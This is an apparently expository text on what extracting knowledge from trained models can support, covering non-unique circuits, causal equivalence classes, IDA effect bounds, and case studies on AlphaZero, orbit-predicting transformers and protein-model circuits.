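Even when the evidence determines the generator, it may not determine the mechanism the trained model uses. Méloux and colleagues showed this for single networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

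Neither of two common strategies gave a unique answer. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interprets the circuit. Several circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that implement it. More than one algorithm matched the network's response to every intervention on its internal states, and the same algorithm matched in several places.

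Mechanisms also differ between networks that behave alike. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carried this information, they replaced the activations of a set of units with those from another input, then checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set they found that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

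Language models also varied, although the exact counts depend on the 90% threshold. He and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture on a task about identifying a person in a sentence. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads and the others needed two. With a 95% threshold, models that differed only in random seed needed two or three.

An extractor can still recover the generator. The rule behind the 30 recurrent networks is an automaton with two states, odd and even, which a network can implement with two units or with four. An extractor that returns the two-state automaton is right in every case. XOR is also the same function whether a network computes it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". If the data contain only the inputs and the result, both descriptions belong to the same equivalence class, and the table of inputs and results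 is a canonical form for them.

The differences between networks matter if the extractor looks in a fixed place. A method that reads the first attention layer may succeed with one seed and fail with the next, because the second network does the computation elsewhere. The differences also matter if the extractor tries inputs that the generator never produces, since networks that agree on the training distribution can disagree on those inputs. They matter too for any claim about how the model itself computes, such as an audit for a hidden mechanism, because the generator is the wrong reference for scoring that claim.

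Designers can check for these problems by training several models on the same generator with different seeds and comparing the canonical forms of the extractor's answers. Differences between the circuits don't hinder recovery of the generator if the canonical forms agree. But if the canonical forms differ even though all the models predict equally well, including on the arrow-by-arrow checks, the extractor's answers probably include details of each network's implementation that aren't properties of the generator.

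## What a good score supports in claims about scientific knowledge

Testbed designers can look up the generator, but scientists who extract knowledge from a model of proteins or planets cannot. At best, an extractor gives them a class of generators that would all have produced the same data. A claim about the world is supported if it holds for every generator in that class. If it holds for only some of them, the evidence doesn't settle whether it is true, even if the extractor scored well in tests.

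The testbed score indicates how far to trust the recovered class. Suppose an extractor finds the right class in 90% of testbed runs, and a real problem resembles the testbed in its equations, amount of data and type of model. A claim that holds for every generator in the recovered class should then be true at least 90% of the time, because it may also be true when the class is wrong. The score can't show that the real problem resembles the testbed. For example, the true generator may be of a kind that the designers never included among their candidates.

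### Four kinds of claim

One example is the class A — B — C — D with linear equations and normal noise, where every variable has mean 0 and variance 1 and neighbours have a correlation of 0.5. Its four members differ only in which variable is the root.

**Predictions** are the safest claims, because all members of the class produce the same data. In every member, D is on average 0.5³ = 0.125 higher in cases where A is one unit higher. This applies only to cases that arise in the same way as the training data. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. Fingers did go with fish in those photographs, but they would not help a model identify fish photographed underwater.

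**Effects of interventions** can differ between members. The table shows how much the second variable changes when someone raises the first by one unit.

| Effect | Root A | Root B | Root C | Root D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on D | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B on D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C on D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B on A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A affects D only if A is the root, so the class allows two possible values for the effect, 0 and 0.125. Every row contains a zero, as do the rows for the other eight effects, so the class doesn't establish that any particular variable affects any other. It does support some weaker claims, such as that setting B changes A, C or both.

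**Mechanisms** are harder still. In every member, A and D are related only through B and C, but the claim that A acts on D through them holds only if A is the root. Claims about how a trained model works need a different class, made up of all the mechanisms that fit the tests on that model. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives an example in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome. The edit might have replaced the old fact, or left it in place but overridden it. When a sentence about the Eiffel Tower was followed by a question about Barack Obama's birthplace, the edited model answered "Rome", which suggests that the edit had overridden the old fact.

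Hidden entities often depend on the choice of description. The small grammar fits its text equally well with one noun category or two, so the text supports the claim that "dogs" and "cats" are interchangeable but not a claim about how many noun categories there are.

Sometimes, though, every member of a class contains a hidden entity. Suppose A is correlated only with B, D only with C, and B and C also with each other. If B caused C, A would be correlated with C, and if C caused B, D would be correlated with B. B and C must therefore share a hidden cause, assuming faithfulness and that sample selection did not create the correlations. The data don't identify that cause or show whether there are several.

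### Computing the possible effects

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, introduced a way to compute such sets. It is now called IDA, for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent". Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson (2014), in *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data*, summarise it in three steps:

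1. Estimate the CPDAG.
2. List the sets of parents that the variable of interest could have in different members of the class.
3. Apply parent adjustment with each set. With linear equations, this means regressing the outcome on the variable and those parents, and the variable's coefficient is one possible effect.

In the chain's class, A has either no parents or one parent, B. Regressing D on A alone gives 0.125. Regressing D on A and B gives A a coefficient of 0, because A adds nothing once B is known. For the effect of B on D, the possible parent sets of B are none, only A, and only C, which give 0.25, 0.25 and 0. A and C can't both be parents of B, because that would create a new unshielded collider.

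Step 2 needs only this check for new colliders at the variable itself. Maathuis and colleagues found that listing every member of the class quickly becomes infeasible beyond about ten variables, and they proved that the local check gives the same distinct values as the full list. The local check doesn't count how many members share each value, but this loses little because the count is not a probability. For example, "no effect" isn't 75% likely just because A has no effect on D in three of the four members.

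Even a set with several values can support a strong claim. If all the values are positive, the effect is positive, and the smallest absolute value is a lower bound on its size. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) accordingly presents IDA as a way to estimate bounds. One of Maathuis and colleagues' examples, with the variables renamed, shows how much this can add to a prediction model:

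L = 0.8K + noise
M = 0.8K + noise
Y = L + M + noise

A regression of Y on all three variables gives K a coefficient of 0, so an extractor that lists the inputs a good predictor relies on would leave K out. Yet raising K by one unit raises Y by 1.6. The edges K — L and K — M are undirected in the CPDAG, so K may have no parents, or its only parent may be L or M. The effect of K on Y is 1.6 if K has no parents and 0.8 if its parent is L or M. Raising K by one unit therefore raises Y by at least 0.8 in every member of the class.

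The set has a single value whenever the CPDAG identifies the effect, which requires every path that could lead from the cause to the outcome to start with a directed edge. For example, the CPDAG A — B → C ← D identifies the effects of B and D on C, but not the effect of A on C.

IDA assumes there are no hidden common causes. Suppose that raising A by one unit raises B by 2, while a hidden cause pushes A and B in opposite directions strongly enough to bring their correlation down to 0.5. The correlations in the chain are unchanged, but A's effect on D is now 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Other hidden causes could make this effect any size, positive or negative. The set containing only 0 and 0.125 is therefore correct only for someone who has grounds to rule out hidden common causes of A and B.

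### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play chess better than any human. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Lisa Schut and Been Kim extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero that people had never discovered, and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions.

Teaching is a useful test because it doesn't require the concept to match anything already in chess books. Chess also makes independent checks easy because its rules are completely known, so anyone can play out a recommended move and see whether it leads to a better position. If two descriptions of a concept recommend the same moves in every position, they are equivalent for a player, and a successful lesson supports both.

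If a grandmaster plays better after the lesson, that supports the claim that the lesson contained something useful about chess. But the grandmaster might have learned it from AlphaZero's example moves rather than from the extracted concept. To separate the two, a comparison group could study equally good moves that don't share the concept. Even a clear advantage over that group would not show the mechanistic claim that AlphaZero itself uses the concept when it chooses a move.

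### Orbits and the law of gravitation

The orbit model of Vafa and colleagues had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated sequences. On new sequences, its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. After training the model further, they searched for formulas that fitted its force predictions and found a different wrong law in each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses.

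As a check, they ran the same search on a second predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search returned Newton's law for every sample, so it could find the law when the necessary quantities were available.

But positions alone may not determine those quantities. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and the simulated planets had at most 1/500 of their star's mass. The simulation also ignored the planets' pull on each other, so a planet twice as heavy would follow almost the same path, although the force on it would be twice as large. Even a perfect model of these orbits could predict a new planet's acceleration but not the force on it. The second predictor's success doesn't remove this problem, because that predictor was given the masses.

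A variant of the experiment comes closer to doing so. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, each orbiting their common centre. The lighter body moves in a proportionally wider orbit, so the positions do contain evidence about the masses. The search again produced a wrong law, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ, where r is the distance. Missing evidence is a less convincing explanation of this failure.

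Under the rule, the original data support the claim that acceleration towards the star falls with the square of the distance, because any generator that produces the same paths has the same accelerations. They don't support the claim that all bodies attract each other in proportion to their masses, because no simulated planet visibly pulled on another.

*From Kepler to Newton* traces part of the model's failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated initial codes. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the learned codes with an R² of only 0.86, which is too rough for computing forces. With continuous coordinates, the result depended on how many past positions the transformer could use:

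| Positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Both transformers learned from the same kind of orbits, so the difference between them comes from a design choice and is not evidence about planets. A report that "the model learned Newton's law" would describe the effect of that choice.

### Circuits in a protein model

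Proteins are a harder case because nobody knows the full answer. ESM2 is a language model trained on the amino-acid sequences of natural proteins. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtoMech, a tool for finding circuits in a small, six-layer version of ESM2. ProtoMech replaces part of every layer with a substitute in which only a few features are active at a time. Each substitute can also draw on features from all earlier layers. The attention outputs, which carry information between positions in the sequence, still come from ESM2.

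The researchers trained ProtoMech on 5 million sequences, then looked for small sets of features that preserved ESM2's performance on two tasks. The tasks were recognising protein families, scored by F1, and predicting how well mutated proteins work, scored by rank correlation with laboratory measurements. The table includes a simpler tool that imitates each layer separately.

| Task | ESM2 | ProtoMech, all features | ProtoMech, circuit | Simpler tool, all features | Simpler tool, circuit |
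|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein families | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Mutations | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

ProtoMech's circuits used less than 1% of its features. For protein families, its large advantage over the simpler tool is good evidence that it is closer to what ESM2 does. For mutations, the two tools differ by only 0.03, and results varied far more than that between proteins, so the scores don't show which tool's circuits are right. 37% of the mutation circuits outperformed ESM2 itself, so those circuits can't be exact accounts of how it works, even if they filter out noise, as Tsui and colleagues think.

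The circuits look biologically sensible. In one circuit, for protein kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules), a feature in the first layer responds to the amino acid arginine. It feeds a feature in the third layer that responds to the HRD motif, three amino acids in the part of the enzyme that carries out the reaction. Features in the fifth layer respond to the sites that bind ATP, the enzyme's source of phosphate.

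Tsui and colleagues labelled the features by hand using known biology, so the independent evidence came from earlier laboratory work. The result supports the claim that a feature of ESM2 detects the HRD motif. The motif's role in the reaction is an older finding that did not come from the model. Natural sequences alone would not establish that role, since a motif can recur because the enzyme needs it or because related proteins inherited it from a common ancestor.

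The mutation data are stronger because a mutation is an intervention. In GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, replacing the amino acid at position 24 with tryptophan improves performance in the laboratory. The mutation also activates a ProtoMech feature for water-avoiding amino acids that face inward. Tsui and colleagues suggest that tryptophan packs the protein's core more tightly and makes it more stable. The measurement supports the mutation's effect, but the packing explanation is still a hypothesis. Measuring stability and binding separately would test it.

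Tsui and colleagues also used the circuits to design new variants of seven proteins, with up to five mutations each. ProtoMech beat the simpler tool in 71% of comparisons, but the scores came from a neural network trained on existing measurements, and no laboratory made the variants. The network had the same architecture and training procedure as the networks that had guided the search for circuits, so it might share their errors. Most of the measured variants had only one or two mutations, so the scores for more heavily mutated designs are extrapolations.

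### Whether a microscope can support planning

Some supporters of microscope AI hope to extract causal relations, not just a list of features, so that people can search for actions that would bring about a result they want. This requires knowing the effects of interventions, which observational data often don't determine. In the class A — B — C — D, someone who wants to raise D can't be sure that changing any other variable will work, because even changing C, the best candidate, has no effect on D if D is the root.

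The opposing argument is that a model trained on text may have more than observational evidence, because people write about experiments. Butkus and Kriegeskorte make this point about language models. Even one published experiment can add a lot of information. Suppose the training text includes the correlations among A, B, C and D and a report that raising A by one unit raises B by 0.5. Only A → B → C → D then remains, so A raises D by 0.125, although nobody has tested this. This conclusion holds even if hidden causes are possible, because a hidden cause of both B and C would make A and C dependent once B is known, but in the data they are independent. The same reasoning rules out a hidden cause of both C and D.

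The argument is sound where the text describes the relevant experiments. It doesn't apply to ESM2 or the orbit models, whose training data contained no descriptions of experiments. A language model may also repeat a false report or mistake a correlation for an effect. Testbed designers can check whether an extractor's causal claims come from experimental reports by training one model with the reports and another without them. If the extractor returns the same definite causal claims from both models, it isn't getting them from the reports.

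### Is class-level success the right standard?

An extractor could find the right class every time and still not identify a single cause. It is fair to call the score too lenient for this reason, but not the rule for claims, since a large class supports few claims. Designers can address the problem by also reporting how many effects each recovered class determines. For A — B — C — D, they would report "correct class, 0 of 12 effects determined".

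An idealised claim can meet the standard if it states its tolerance. Without that allowance, others might find the standard too strict, because useful science is full of idealisations. Planets pull on each other, so their orbits are not exact ellipses, but astronomers would lose a great deal if they discarded Kepler's laws. "This orbit is an ellipse to within 1%" can hold for every member of a class even if "this orbit is an ellipse" holds for none. Similarly, someone who regards effects below 0.2 as negligible can conclude that A has no important effect on D. All four members agree on that, provided there are no hidden causes.

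An idealisation that suits one purpose can fail for another. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on the moves of Othello games, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Such a board is good enough for choosing a legal move but might be wrong about which player has more pieces. Anyone who sets a tolerance should therefore state the use it is meant for.

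A third objection is that scientists regularly choose the simplest theory that fits, so perhaps they can choose one member of a class in the same way. Simplicity can't decide between the members of the chain's class, because all four have three arrows and the same number of coefficients. Where simplicity does single out one member, the choice is only as good as the assumption that simpler generators are more likely to be the true ones.

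Newton's law is admired for its simplicity, but it isn't a counterexample, because it also explains things that Kepler's ellipses don't cover, and evidence about those things separates the two theories. *From Kepler to Newton* isn't clear evidence for preferring simplicity either. The researchers limited the transformer to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. The transformer with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so scientists who didn't know the law and judged by accuracy would have kept the ellipses.

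### Wording a finding

A finding should state the kind of data, the assumptions, the claim that every member of the equivalence class supports, and the main open question. It should be accompanied by how the extractor performed on the testbed and how the real problem differs from the testbed. The table gives some examples.

| Tempting wording | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| A controls D. | In observational data, and assuming no hidden common causes, raising A by one unit raises D by 0.125 or not at all. |
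| The orbits reveal the law of gravitation. | In these orbits, acceleration towards the star falls with the square of the distance. The data don't show how force depends on a planet's mass. |
| The model discovered how kinases work. | One feature of ESM2 responds to the HRD motif, which earlier experiments had linked to the enzyme's activity. |

The ProtoMech paper describes pathways that align with known motifs. A later post by the AMIR Lab, the group behind the project, makes the stronger claim that ESM2 "had independently learned complex biochemistry". The paper's claim is better supported, because recognising a motif in a sequence doesn't require knowing the chemistry that makes it important.

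### Choosing the next experiment

If an important question remains open, researchers can work out what each member of the class predicts for each possible experiment. The best experiment divides the class into the smallest groups. The table shows this comparison for A — B — C — D, assuming the four members are equally plausible and researchers can see which variables respond.

| Variable set from outside | Roots the result can separate | Average number of members left |
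|---|---|---|
| A | A from B, C and D | 2.5 |
| B | A from B from C and D | 1.5 |
| C | A and B from C from D | 1.5 |
| D | D from A, B and C | 2.5 |

Setting B or C is the better choice for finding the whole graph. Someone who only wants to know whether A affects D can set either A or B, since either experiment shows whether A is the root. If they set A, watching B is more efficient than watching D. If A is the root, B changes by 0.5 and D by only 0.125, so detecting the change in D would take about 20 times as many cases.

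IDA can also help choose experiments, but for a different purpose. To find genes that affect how much vitamin B₂ a bacterium produces, Maathuis and colleagues proposed ranking genes by the smallest absolute value in each gene's set of possible effects, then testing the highest-ranked ones in the laboratory. This favours genes that are sure to matter. It gives no guidance in the chain's class, where every set contains 0. To reduce uncertainty, researchers should look for effects whose possible values lie far apart.

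When researchers can't intervene, they can look for natural cases where the members' predictions differ. Astronomers can't change a planet's mass, but they can observe systems in which heavy planets pass close to one another. In those systems, fixed ellipses and Newton's law predict different positions.
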